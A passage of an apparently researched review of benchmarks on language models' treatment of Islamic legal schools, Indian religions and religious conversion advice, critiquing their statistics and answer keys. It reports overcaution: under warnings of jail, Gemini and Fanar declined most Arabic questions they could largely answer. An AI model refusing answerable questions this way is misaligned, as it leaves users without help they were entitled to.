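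Some wrong answers match the teaching of no school of Islamic law. For example, *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was still telling users in mid-2025 that washing the knees was a preferred step of the ablution before prayer.

### The same questions about four schools

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, took the question about the funeral prayer and 119 others from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Most concern worship, such as prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, and some concern marriage and divorce. The researchers asked six models each question in English and Arabic, once for each of four schools. The resulting set of 960 questions is called FiqhQA, after *fiqh*, the Arabic word for jurisprudence. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives the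 percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models, including Fanar, a small model from Qatar.

| Model | Language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 30 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 31 | 26 | 28 | 17 |
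| Fanar | Arabic | 31 | 29 | 28 | 23 |

In English, GPT-4o's best and worst scores for the four schools differ by 19 points, and Gemini's differ by 16. Atif and colleagues write that GPT-4o's gap does not appear for Fanar or Gemini, but their figures support this only for Fanar. With only 120 questions per school, some gap would appear by chance. If GPT-4o were equally accurate on all four schools, it would still show a gap of 19 points or more about one time in 60. Gemini would show a gap of 16 points or more about one time in 17. But the schools' scores fall in the same order for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

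Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned from more Hanafi text, since Hanafi material seems to be the most plentiful online. The number of followers can't fully explain the results, because the Hanbali school has the fewest and comes second. The amount of English text may matter more. South Asian Hanafis and Saudi institutions have published a lot of religious advice online in English, whereas Malikis write mostly in Arabic and French. GPT-4o's Arabic results fit this explanation, since the gap between schools shrinks to four points and the model gets slightly more Hanafi rulings completely wrong than any other school's. Gemini's results fit less well, because its Arabic scores still differ by 14 points between schools.

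The answer key could also have favoured the Hanafi school. The researchers knew that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. If similar mistakes remain in the Maliki reference answers, models would lose marks for correct Maliki rulings. However, a faulty Maliki key should lower every model's Maliki score in both languages. Fanar scored the same on Hanafi and Maliki rulings in English, and GPT-4o's gap nearly disappeared in Arabic, so the key probably explains only part of the gap.

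GPT-4o's role in the test is another weakness. It drafted the questions and reference answers from the encyclopedia, translated them into English and graded all the models, including itself. People checked the texts and a tenth of the grades, but GPT-4o's grades agreed with theirs less well in Arabic (0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than in English (0.77). This matters for the finding that every model did worse in Arabic. GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, but its wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the difference was a rise in partly correct answers, which could mean that the Arabic answers were less complete or that the grading was stricter.

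FiqhQA shows that models make more errors on some schools than on others, at least in English. It can't show whether the wrong answers favour one school's rulings, because GPT-4o compared each answer only with the ruling of the school in the question. The dataset contains all four schools' rulings on every question, so anyone with the models' wrong answers could check how many of them match another school, but nobody seems to have published that check.

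### Saying "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know a Maliki ruling could say so instead of supplying another school's. Muslim jurists have a saying that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. To test whether models would admit not knowing, Atif and colleagues repeated 12 questions per school in each language, with an added warning that a wrong answer could do extreme harm and that the model would go to jail for guessing.

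With the warning, Gemini declined about 90% of the Arabic questions and answered nearly all the others correctly. Without it, Gemini had been at least partly correct on 77% of the Arabic questions, so most of the answers it withheld would probably have been of some use. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions despite the same warning, and got about 45% of them wrong.

When a stricter warning added that the person asking would face prison and a fine, Fanar declined to answer 84% of the questions in Arabic but only 4% in English. Without a warning, it had been completely wrong about equally often in the two languages (24% and 26%), so its refusals had little to do with how well it could answer the questions.

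For a small tradition, it matters most whether a model declines more often to answer questions about the schools it has the least information about. Atif and colleagues don't report refusals by school, and twelve questions per school would be too few to tell.

Without such warnings, models seldom decline to answer. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about Islamic legal texts, and none declined more than 4% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, at 3.7%, and most of its refusals were on questions about which other jurists a book mentions.

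### Which school a model picks when nobody names one

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tests which school of law a model defaults to, as well as its accuracy. The benchmark has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadith and law. Of the law questions, 800 name no school and offer four valid rulings, each from a different school. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

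The 26 models leaned in different directions. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that dominant traditions replace smaller ones, because all the models would lean Hanafi if they defaulted to the school with the most followers.

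Abdelaal and colleagues add that only Claude Opus 4.5's lean remains statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 models. This can't be right if every model answered all 800 questions. They measured the distance from an even split with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

An even split of 800 questions would give each school 200. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, or about 285 times, which adds 85²/200, or about 36, to the chi-squared statistic. Its other choices add at least 12, for a total of at least 48. The corrected significance threshold is about 14.9, which Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded with 16.06. A model that chose the Hanafi ruling 32% of the time would also exceed it, with at least 21.

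The significance results would make sense if the models had answered fewer than about 250 of the 800 questions. The published scores by school also suggest a smaller sample. The benchmark has 3,200 law questions with a single correct answer, but nearly all of these scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 203 Hanafi, 199 Maliki, 180 Shafi'i and 178 Hanbali questions. Leans of this size would almost certainly be real on 800 questions, but on 250 most of them could be chance.

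Overlap between the options complicates the 25% baseline. One question asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Only the Hanafi option treats the marriage as valid, and the other three give the opposite ruling in different words. A model equally likely to answer "valid" or "invalid" would choose the Hanafi option half the time, while one that followed the majority of schools would never choose it. If many questions are like this, a lean towards one school may partly reflect how often that school is alone in its ruling, or whether the model favours its wording of a shared ruling.

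An even split can be misleading too. Because the options appear in random order, a model that always chose the first one would look perfectly balanced. A model that knew all four rulings and chose evenly among them would still omit three schools from every answer, because the instructions asked for a single letter. More accurate models did tend to choose more evenly, but the correlation between accuracy and the size of the lean was −0.38, so accuracy accounts for only about 14% of the variation. An even split is also of limited value if users never learn that the other rulings exist.

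The Arabic models' Hanafi lean more plausibly comes from Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian text than from Gulf text. The Hanafi school was the official school of the Ottoman Empire and still influences family law in Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the models lean Hanafi because Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, the ruling families of Kuwait, Bahrain and Abu Dhabi follow the Maliki school, and Oman is largely Ibadi.

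In the newest published results, from May 2026, Ansari ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard with 94.2%. Ansari is an assistant that searches the Qur'an, hadith collections and an encyclopedia of Islamic law before it answers. Its instructions are to present the schools' main positions fairly and not to declare one correct. Kadous and colleagues, who built it, report that it nevertheless leans Shafi'i on the default questions. The test accepts only a letter as an answer, so Ansari can't follow those instructions there, and the lean may not appear in its ordinary answers. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) rated Gemini and Claude the most consistent of six assistants on Islamic law, but a model that always gives the same school's view would also be consistent.

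### Accuracy on each school

When the questions did name a school, GPT-4o got 75.9% of the Hanafi questions right, 76.9% of the Maliki, 78.3% of the Shafi'i and 83.7% of the Hanbali. The Hanafi school came first in FiqhQA's English results but last here. With about 200 questions per school, a gap this large between the best and worst scores would appear by chance roughly one time in four. But 19 of the 26 models did better on Hanbali questions than on Hanafi ones, and the average scores across all the models were 77% for Hanbali and 73% for Hanafi.

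The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because IslamicMMLU is entirely in Arabic and GPT-4o had almost no Hanafi advantage in FiqhQA's Arabic half. FiqhQA asks the same 120 questions about every school, whereas IslamicMMLU asks different questions about each, so its Hanafi questions may be harder. The five most accurate models all did slightly better on Hanafi questions than on Hanbali ones, which could happen if some of the Hanafi questions were too hard for weaker models.

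IslamicMMLU therefore offers weak evidence that models make more errors on some schools than on others, and the differences it shows don't favour the school with the most followers. It comes closer than FiqhQA to showing that errors lean towards particular schools. Abdelaal and colleagues examined the mistakes on law questions and found that models sometimes gave the ruling of a different school from the one named in the question. They don't say how often this happened or which schools' rulings the models gave instead.

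Finding out whether the errors favour one school would probably not require another test. In 820 of the questions, the model has to pick the named school's ruling from four options, and the wrong options are other schools' rulings or plausible variations. For example, the Shafi'i position is that praying in congregation is a duty of the community as a whole. The wrong options include the Maliki view that it is recommended and the Hanbali view that it is each individual's duty. Counting the model's wrong answers by school, and correcting for how often each school's ruling appears among the wrong options, would show whether the errors favour any of them.

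These questions were built with a series of OpenAI models, which extracted rulings from an Egyptian encyclopedia of the four schools. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo then checked 213 questions and rejected three, two of which had attributed a ruling to the wrong school. At that rate, about 1% of the questions would contain the same error the benchmark is meant to detect. This is too few to distort the overall scores, but it could matter for a strong model that makes few mistakes.

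### Models built for Arabic

Arabic-specialised models have so far been a disappointing remedy, even though most classical Islamic law is written in Arabic. On IslamicMMLU's law questions, they scored between 59.5% and 77.4%, compared with 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The best of them was Fanar-Sadiq, a version of Fanar that searches Islamic sources.

Jais 2, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi, scored 64.4% on law and only 48.1% on the Qur'an. *Jais 2* (2026), its developers' paper, is more positive, describing the model as combining "broad religious knowledge with strong reasoning capabilities". The developers tested it on four other sets of multiple-choice questions, including one they wrote. Both results may be accurate, since knowing how Muslims celebrate a holiday is different from identifying the text of a particular verse.

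Other tests have produced results similar to IslamicMMLU's. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 questions about inheritance law, which assigns each relative a fraction of the estate. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored above 90%, while Fanar and the Saudi model ALLaM scored below 50%. Inheritance problems require calculation as well as knowledge, so they favour models that reason well. But ALLaM also did worse than GPT-4 in *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, which tested only Maliki law. Both models struggled there with rulings that depend on context.

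Model size is an obvious confounder, because ALLaM has 7 billion parameters and the version of Fanar tested in FiqhQA has 9 billion, far fewer than the leading general models are thought to have. Fanar did well for its size. It matched GPT-4o in Arabic, and its English scores for the Hanafi, Hanbali and Maliki schools were identical. Atif and colleagues suggest that its training text may have covered the schools more equally. If so, equal treatment of the schools could depend more on the balance of the training text than on the amount of Arabic in it.

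### Seven schools, but no scores by school

IslamicLegalBench covers the widest range of schools. An expert in Islamic law drew questions from 38 legal texts from seven schools, written over some 1,200 years, and the researchers developed these questions into 718 test items of 13 types. Elmahjub and colleagues count three of the schools as Shi'i, but only two of the schools they list are Shi'i, the Ja'fari (or Twelver) and the Zaydi. The third is the Zahiri, a literalist school usually considered Sunni, which has few followers today.

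GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct. This figure gives the 13 question types equal weight, so the five questions that compare schools count as much as the 267 that ask whether a particular book covers a particular topic. If every question counts equally, GPT-5's score rises to 77% (553 of 718). The higher figure isn't necessarily fairer, because the questions about topics seem too easy. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst model overall, got 98% of them right, presumably because the answer is nearly always "yes".

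Some of the questions contain a false premise. One describes *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a well-known Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one and asks what makes its method distinctively Maliki. Weaker models responded by describing its supposed Maliki features. Elmahjub and colleagues write that six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, but their detailed results show five. The worst, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 44 of 51, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four each. Ansari, which the same researchers tested later, accepted 3.9%, but its overall score of 64.5% was slightly below GPT-5's. A model that accepts a premise like the one about *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'* does misrepresent a school, but because the question led it towards the mistake, the error doesn't show which school the model would favour by itself.

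The answer key may again be unreliable. Elmahjub and colleagues illustrate fabrication with a question about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays in advance for goods delivered later. They asked for Abu Hanifa's conditions and marked Claude Sonnet 4.5 down for adding that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery. But the *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual, contains both conditions, though it requires a place of delivery only for goods that are costly to transport. Claude's answer was still incomplete, but the two conditions marked as fabrications are part of Hanafi law.

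Elmahjub and colleagues recorded the school behind every source text but report no scores by school. IslamicLegalBench shows that models often get Islamic law wrong and rarely admit ignorance, but not whether their errors are random, more common for some schools, or tilted towards one school's positions. Even scores by school might not be enough to judge this for the smallest schools, since only two of the 38 texts are Zahiri and three are Zaydi.

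### The schools the tests leave out

FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU contain no Shi'i law. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes about 15% of the world's Muslims, and they plan to add Shi'i law. None of the three benchmarks covers the Ibadi school. The tests that report results by school therefore compare only four large Sunni schools and leave out the Muslims whose law AI models are most likely to replace.

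*SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) put 88 questions to 15 models in English and Hindi to test whether they favoured Sunni or Shi'i positions. The results differed considerably between the two languages, so a model's preference in English is a poor guide to its answers in Hindi. But a default preference doesn't show whether a model would state Shi'i law correctly if someone asked for it by name. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a Persian benchmark, includes questions about Shi'i law and belief that could help to test this.

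Ja'fari law would also make directional errors easier to recognise. It permits temporary marriage, in which a couple agree in advance how long the marriage will last, but all four Sunni schools forbid it. An answer that the Ja'fari school forbids temporary marriage would attribute the Sunni ruling to a Shi'i school, without the ambiguity of the funeral prayer example. A few hundred such questions would test the replacement argument more directly than any existing benchmark.

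## Which religions models mention and favour when none is named

Many requests don't name a religion, so they don't have a single right answer the way a question about Maliki law does. Someone who asks for a story about an Indian wedding, or for advice after a death, may get an answer that draws on whichever tradition the model supplies, or on none. Researchers have compared these default answers with a census, opinion surveys and readers' expectations, and their findings depend heavily on which comparison they use.

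### Births, weddings and deaths in India

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers collected 100 stories from each of 72 prompts. Some prompts asked for a story in a new conversation each time. Others showed the model the stories it had already written and asked for "another" or "a different" one. Half the prompts also asked for the characters' caste, or hereditary social group. The researchers read every story, identified the religion from its gods, rites and places of worship, and compared the totals with official population figures.

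The table gives their results for Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, as percentages. "General castes" is the official term for people outside the groups that qualify for affirmative action, and it mostly covers the traditionally higher castes.

| Group and type of story | Population | Plain request | "Another" story | "A different" story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus, births | 80 | 98 | 95 | 100 |
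| Hindus, deaths | 80 | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Hindus, weddings | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| General castes, births | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |
| General castes, deaths | 20 | 77 | 23 | 23 |
| General castes, weddings | 20 | 84 | 39 | 42 |

None of the model's 300 wedding stories described a Muslim wedding, although Muslims make up 19% of the state's population and a proportional set would include more than 50. Asking for variety often changed the mix of castes, sometimes too much. The General castes make up 27% of Rajasthan's population, but their share of its birth stories fell from 70% to 16% when the prompt asked for "another" story. The same requests barely raised the share of Muslims, who never exceeded 8% of any set of stories.

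Seth and colleagues' figures show that the plain request significantly overrepresented Hindus in ten of the twelve cases, although they write that it did so in every state and for every ritual. Both exceptions come from Odisha, an eastern Indian state whose population is 94% Hindu. Only 83% of the death stories for Odisha were Hindu after a plain request, 46% after a request for "another" story and 3% after a request for "a different" one. Many of the rest described what the model called tribal rites.

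The Odisha stories used the word "tribal" without naming any particular people and portrayed death as a celebration with music and dance, which undercuts what looks like a gain for minority traditions. They also contained the most inventions. About 18% of their caste names matched nothing in official lists or on the web, compared with 2.4% in Uttar Pradesh, and 96 stories named rituals that don't exist. When asked for "a different" story, the model produced the same general kind 97 times out of 100, perhaps because its input included its earlier stories and it continued the pattern. The statistical tests assume the stories are independent, but they were not.

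Odisha also shows a problem with using the census as the standard. Scheduled Tribes, as India officially calls its indigenous peoples, make up 22% of the state's population, but the census records only 4% of the state's people under any religion other than Hinduism and Islam. It must therefore count most tribal people as Hindu. Some of them presumably are, but a form with no code for Sarna would also produce this result. A model that matched the census exactly could still leave out traditions whose followers the census counts as Hindu.

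Seth and colleagues argue that the model's bias has a "winner-takes-all quality" and is stronger than the bias in its training text, as the earlier argument about choosing the most likely answer predicts. If the training text matched Uttar Pradesh's population, the formula for preference tuning would need a power of about 3.2 to turn a ratio of 80 to 19 into 98 to 1. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training text contained. Seth and colleagues reason that plenty of digitised text by and about Indian Muslims exists, so a shortage of data can't explain why Muslims are nearly absent from the model's output.

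The relevant share is probably narrower than that, because it should count only texts that don't name a religion. Someone describing a Muslim wedding in English will often call it a Muslim wedding or a *nikah*, while someone describing a Hindu wedding in Uttar Pradesh may just call it a wedding. If 98% of the texts with no religious label describe Hindu weddings, the model has reproduced the pattern in its sources without exaggerating it. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on a model with public training text, such as OLMo.

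The study found one clear departure from the dominant custom. When the prompts asked for variety, more than half of the Rajasthan couples were from different caste groups, compared with only about 2% of real marriages there. Choosing each partner's caste separately at random would produce a similar rate. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model was swapping labels within a standard plot, which would also explain why the "tribal" stories had so little in them.

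A 500-word story about one wedding has room for only one couple, so the omission in this test is not a fault in any single story and appears only across hundreds of them. A direct request for a Muslim wedding does produce one. The omission matters more to a publisher who generates a thousand stories for schoolbooks than to a parent who wants one bedtime story.

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and Seth and colleagues tested it only in English. No published study appears to have repeated their comparison with the census on a current model. The closest newer study of stories, *TALES* (2025), measured accuracy instead of how often each group appears. In it, 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions marked errors in stories that six models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages. Errors were common in every model's stories, and more common in the Indian languages and for less-known regions.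 Yet the models answered direct questions about the same cultural facts surprisingly accurately. This gap resembles the earlier finding that models have information about less popular US states but seldom name them.

Caste still affects newer models' judgements. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), models including GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen rated possible marriage partners. Ratings fell as the distance between two people's castes grew, and fell most for Dalits, the people whom the caste system once treated as untouchable. These models preferred matches within a caste, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's stories included many couples from different castes. A model that writes approvingly of mixed marriages may therefore still rate them lower when asked for a score.

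Counting a story as Hindu also hides which kind of Hindu life it describes. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), an interview study, describes an AI system confusing Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, with the god Rama. AI systems also signalled caste with diets and accessories that didn't always fit Hindu life in Bangladesh, where Hindus are a minority. They pictured Tantra, a group of esoteric traditions, with skulls, fire and darkness. Interviews can't show how often such errors happen, but they show that AI systems can replace one form of Hinduism with another, an error that a count of Hindus and Muslims would miss.

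### Opinion surveys in Asia

Surveys give a finer standard than a census because they record what people think as well as which religion they belong to. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. It used the probability a model gave to each answer option, rather than written answers, and compared this with the percentage of people who had chosen that option.

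Their main score, which they call representativeness, is the average over all questions of

1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale for the model's distribution to match the public's. On a question with four options, a score of 95% means that the two would match if 15% of the model's answers moved by one step. A score of 90% means that 30% would have to move by one step.

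Shankar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. The gap may be smaller than these scores suggest. Both non-religious figures are identical to the scores for government and politics questions alone, and the models scored lower on the other non-religious questions. GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini scored 89.5% on the remaining topics. Two other measures of distance hardly changed between religious and non-religious questions, and for Gemini both suggested a slightly closer match on religion.

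These scores also provide little information about minorities, because they compare a model with a whole country. A model that reproduced the majority's views and ignored everybody else's could still score well. The evidence about particular groups comes from a different test, IndiBias, in which a model judges whether positive or negative scenarios about Indian religious groups are more plausible. Shankar and colleagues converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and subtracted each group's positive rating from its negative one. A score above zero means GPT-4o-Mini rated the negative scenarios as more plausible.

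| Group | Score | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shia | +28.9 | Bohra Muslim | −1.2 |
| Sunni | +23.3 | Christian | −5.0 |
| Jain | +16.8 | Sikh | −9.3 |
| Parsi | +16.5 | Sufi | −10.1 |
| Buddhist | +4.3 | Hindu | −13.0 |
| Bahá'í | +4.1 | | |

The Hindu majority scores best, as the replacement argument would predict, but population size doesn't explain the other scores. Sunnis are the largest religious minority in India and have the second-worst score, while Christians and Sikhs, each about 2% of the population, score well. Labels seem to matter more than size: most Bohras are Shia and most Sufi orders are Sunni, yet both groups score far better than "Shia" and "Sunni" do. English news reports often use "Shia" and "Sunni" in describing sectarian violence, whereas "Sufi" tends to appear beside poetry and music, and the model may have learned these associations.

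The differences are also fairly small. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 29 points means winning about 54% of comparisons instead of 50%. GPT-4o-Mini did well on a more obvious test, choosing the less stereotyped of two sentences about religion 92% of the time. But the task was to choose the more socially acceptable sentence, so a model could pass by picking the one people would consider more polite.

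Shankar and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Telling a model "You are a citizen of [country]" moved its answers closer to that country's. Asking in a local language did too, although the size of the improvement depended on the measure. The next table gives the Hellinger distance, which Peterson also used, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both run from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model and place | Language | Jensen–Shannon divergence, English → local | Hellinger distance, English → local |
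|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sri Lanka | Sinhala | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan | Chinese | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea | Korean | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |

The largest improvement may not have helped minorities. Most Sinhala speakers are Buddhists, while Sri Lanka's Hindus and most of its Muslims speak Tamil, so asking in Sinhala could bring a model closer to national opinion by moving it towards the views of the Buddhist majority. Researchers would have to compare the model's answers with those of each religious group separately to find out, which the survey data should allow. All three models in the table are also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

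### Everyday advice that leaves religion out

The two newest tests come from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, which also ran the survey of American adults discussed earlier. Its members are Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, the ethicist Paul Martens says the university wants the same accuracy for other faiths as for its own. According to an interview on Sinai and Synapses, however, the idea came from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports that the consortium presented its results in Athens in May 2026 alongside a speech by Gerrit W. Gong, one of that church's twelve apostles.

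*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test, the AllFaith benchmark. In it, 27 models answer 150 everyday questions that don't mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checks each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and a single mention is enough for full credit.

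The answers mentioned religion about 8% of the time on average. The 1,125 Americans surveyed expected it far more often, according to Axios's figures by topic.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. Two language models filtered these under instructions to keep a question only if a strong answer "would likely be incomplete if it ignored religion" or something similar. The researchers picked 205 of the remaining questions and added 138 from religious sources. After surveying people about all 343, they kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models'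 answers.

Choosing the questions with the largest gaps guarantees a larger average gap. If the gaps on all 343 questions were normally distributed with a mean of 30 points and a standard deviation of 20, the largest 150 would average about 48. The benchmark is reasonable for tracking whether models improve on the questions where they did worst, but it doesn't measure how often models leave religion out of everyday advice in general.

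The survey has weaknesses too. Participants were told that they would read "ethical, moral or religious questions", which put religion in their minds, and that the questions might come up between "two ordinary people". A person may well expect a friend to mention God without expecting, or wanting, a chatbot to do so. The average rating was close to 3 on a five-point scale, meaning "Maybe". Participants rated "How old is the universe?" as one of the questions likely to get a religious answer, and they may have been predicting what some of their neighbours would say.

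Wingate and colleagues say that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. But in the figures by topic, models mentioned religion more often for grief than for ethics. The scoring may also have been stricter than they intended, since one answer they present as containing no religion advises the user to talk to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor".

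Even so, 8% is low for questions the researchers chose because religion seemed relevant. David Wingate, who leads the project, told Sinai and Synapses that he doubts anyone designed this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models hardly mention religion, so he thinks the omission probably emerges from training. Raters' preference for familiar answers could contribute if they are used to therapist-style advice. Grok, from Elon Musk's company, mentioned religion most, and Wingate says Chinese and open models came closer to Grok than to the other leading models. He had not yet tested newer models.

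For minority traditions, the benchmark's main weakness is that it treats all religions as interchangeable. A model that ended every answer with "you could also talk to your pastor" would score 100% without mentioning a Sikh, a Jain or a Pagan. The benchmark compares religion with secular advice, and religious people as a whole are not a minority in the United States. Wingate and colleagues say they measured whether religion appears, not how well or fairly models present it, and Wingate describes the quality of the answers as a second phase of the work.

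### Advice on changing religion

The consortium's other test does distinguish between religions. Israelsen and colleagues, who work at Brigham Young University and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. With 14 categories, including atheists and agnostics, there are 182 ordered pairs, which gave 3,640 answers in all. GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each category, the researchers then calculated

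preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

If a model's answers average 5 when people want to become Sikhs and 4 when Sikhs want to leave, its preference for Sikhism is +1. A model that encourages or discourages every change equally scores about zero for every religion. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. The next table shows some of these results alongside each religion's approximate size.

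| Category | Followers worldwide | Average treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni Islam | over 1.5 billion | Nearly even |
| Catholicism | 1.4 billion | Favoured, by all 20 models |
| Sikhism | 25 to 30 million | Favoured |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 9 million | Disfavoured, by all 20 models |
| Bahá'í Faith | 5 to 8 million | Favoured |

Two religions with fewer than ten million followers each are at opposite ends of the ranking, so size alone doesn't decide how models treat a religion. If it did, Sunni Islam would be near the top and the Bahá'í Faith near the bottom. The result doesn't refute the argument that models replace minority accounts with dominant ones, because a model could encourage people to become Bahá'ís while describing Bahá'í teaching badly.

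The averages hide much disagreement between models. In nine of the 14 categories, no clear majority of models leaned either way. Grok and Anthropic's models leaned against the Bahá'í Faith, according to Religion News Service. Buddhism averaged out nearly even only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while four other models, including GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20, strongly disfavoured it. Differences between models, including in how they treated particular religions, accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that tuning causes much of this variation, since companies train on broadly similar text.

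The 20 models were unanimous only about Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses. If each model's preference were a coin toss, all 20 would agree about a given category roughly once in 500,000 tries. The models aren't independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but noise is still unlikely to explain these two results, though it may explain some of the others. The researchers tested rewordings of the question on only four categories, which did not include the Bahá'í Faith or Sikhism.

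A weakness in the ratings could also affect the Bahá'í result in particular. Six human raters mostly agreed with GPT 5.4 on a sample of 28 answers, but they disagreed with it about Gemini's answers, which often present a new faith as an extension of the old one. Gemini told a Hindu user that becoming a Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". This is close to what Bahá'ís teach, since they regard Krishna, the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad as messengers of the same God. The human raters read such answers as strong encouragement. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT 5.4 rated them higher or lower than people did.

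Bahá'í teaching may explain much of the religion's favourable treatment. It accepts the founders of most other religions, which gives a model little to warn about, whereas Jehovah's Witnesses shun some former members and reject the Trinity. When a Protestant considered joining the Witnesses, GPT 5.4 listed these points and recommended reading the Witnesses' own publications, mainstream Christian critiques, academic overviews and testimony from former members. A cautious friend might give the same advice, but the answer also told the user to compare the Witnesses' teachings with "early Christian belief", as if that were a neutral standard. Witnesses maintain that they have restored early Christian belief, and the larger churches dispute this.

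Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether the uneven treatment amounts to bias, because religions differ in their demands on members and in whether they welcome converts. Wingate, however, told Sinai and Synapses that the treatment is unfair, because anyone could list grievances about any religion. He guesses that companies corrected early models' hostility towards Jews and Muslims after public criticism, and that nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, who are the subject of much negative writing online. If he is right, a small tradition's treatment depends partly on whether it has advocates whom AI companies listen to. A fairer test of the warnings would check whether models mention comparable drawbacks, such as being cut off by relatives, for every religion where they occur.

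The funding and authorship are relevant because Latter-day Saints are one of the 14 categories and the models somewhat disfavoured them. The B. H. Roberts Foundation, which focuses on Latter-day Saint history and issues, helped fund both studies. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of AllFaith's 150 questions, compared with 15 from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish sources together. This does not make the results wrong. The unanimous findings concern two other churches, and the paper prints the question used in the conversion test, so anyone can repeat it.

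In AllFaith, models usually leave religion out of everyday advice, which suggests a secular default, but in the other study they treat atheism as something to leave. The questions probably explain the difference. AllFaith's questions don't mention religion, so models draw on the huge amount of secular writing about relationships and stress. When someone describes being attracted to a faith, models draw on writing about conversion, much of it by believers. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic who was attracted to agnosticism to explore the doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders.

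Naming a religion can change the style of an answer as well as its advice. Joshua Tom of Seattle Pacific University and his co-authors asked models to write sermons for clergy of different races and religions. The sermons for evangelical Protestant pastors were easier to read than those for rabbis and imams, according to CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The difference could come from a stereotype of plain-spoken pastors and learned rabbis, or reflect how their real sermons differ. Comparing the generated sermons with real ones would help to decide which.

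### The objection that nobody should ask

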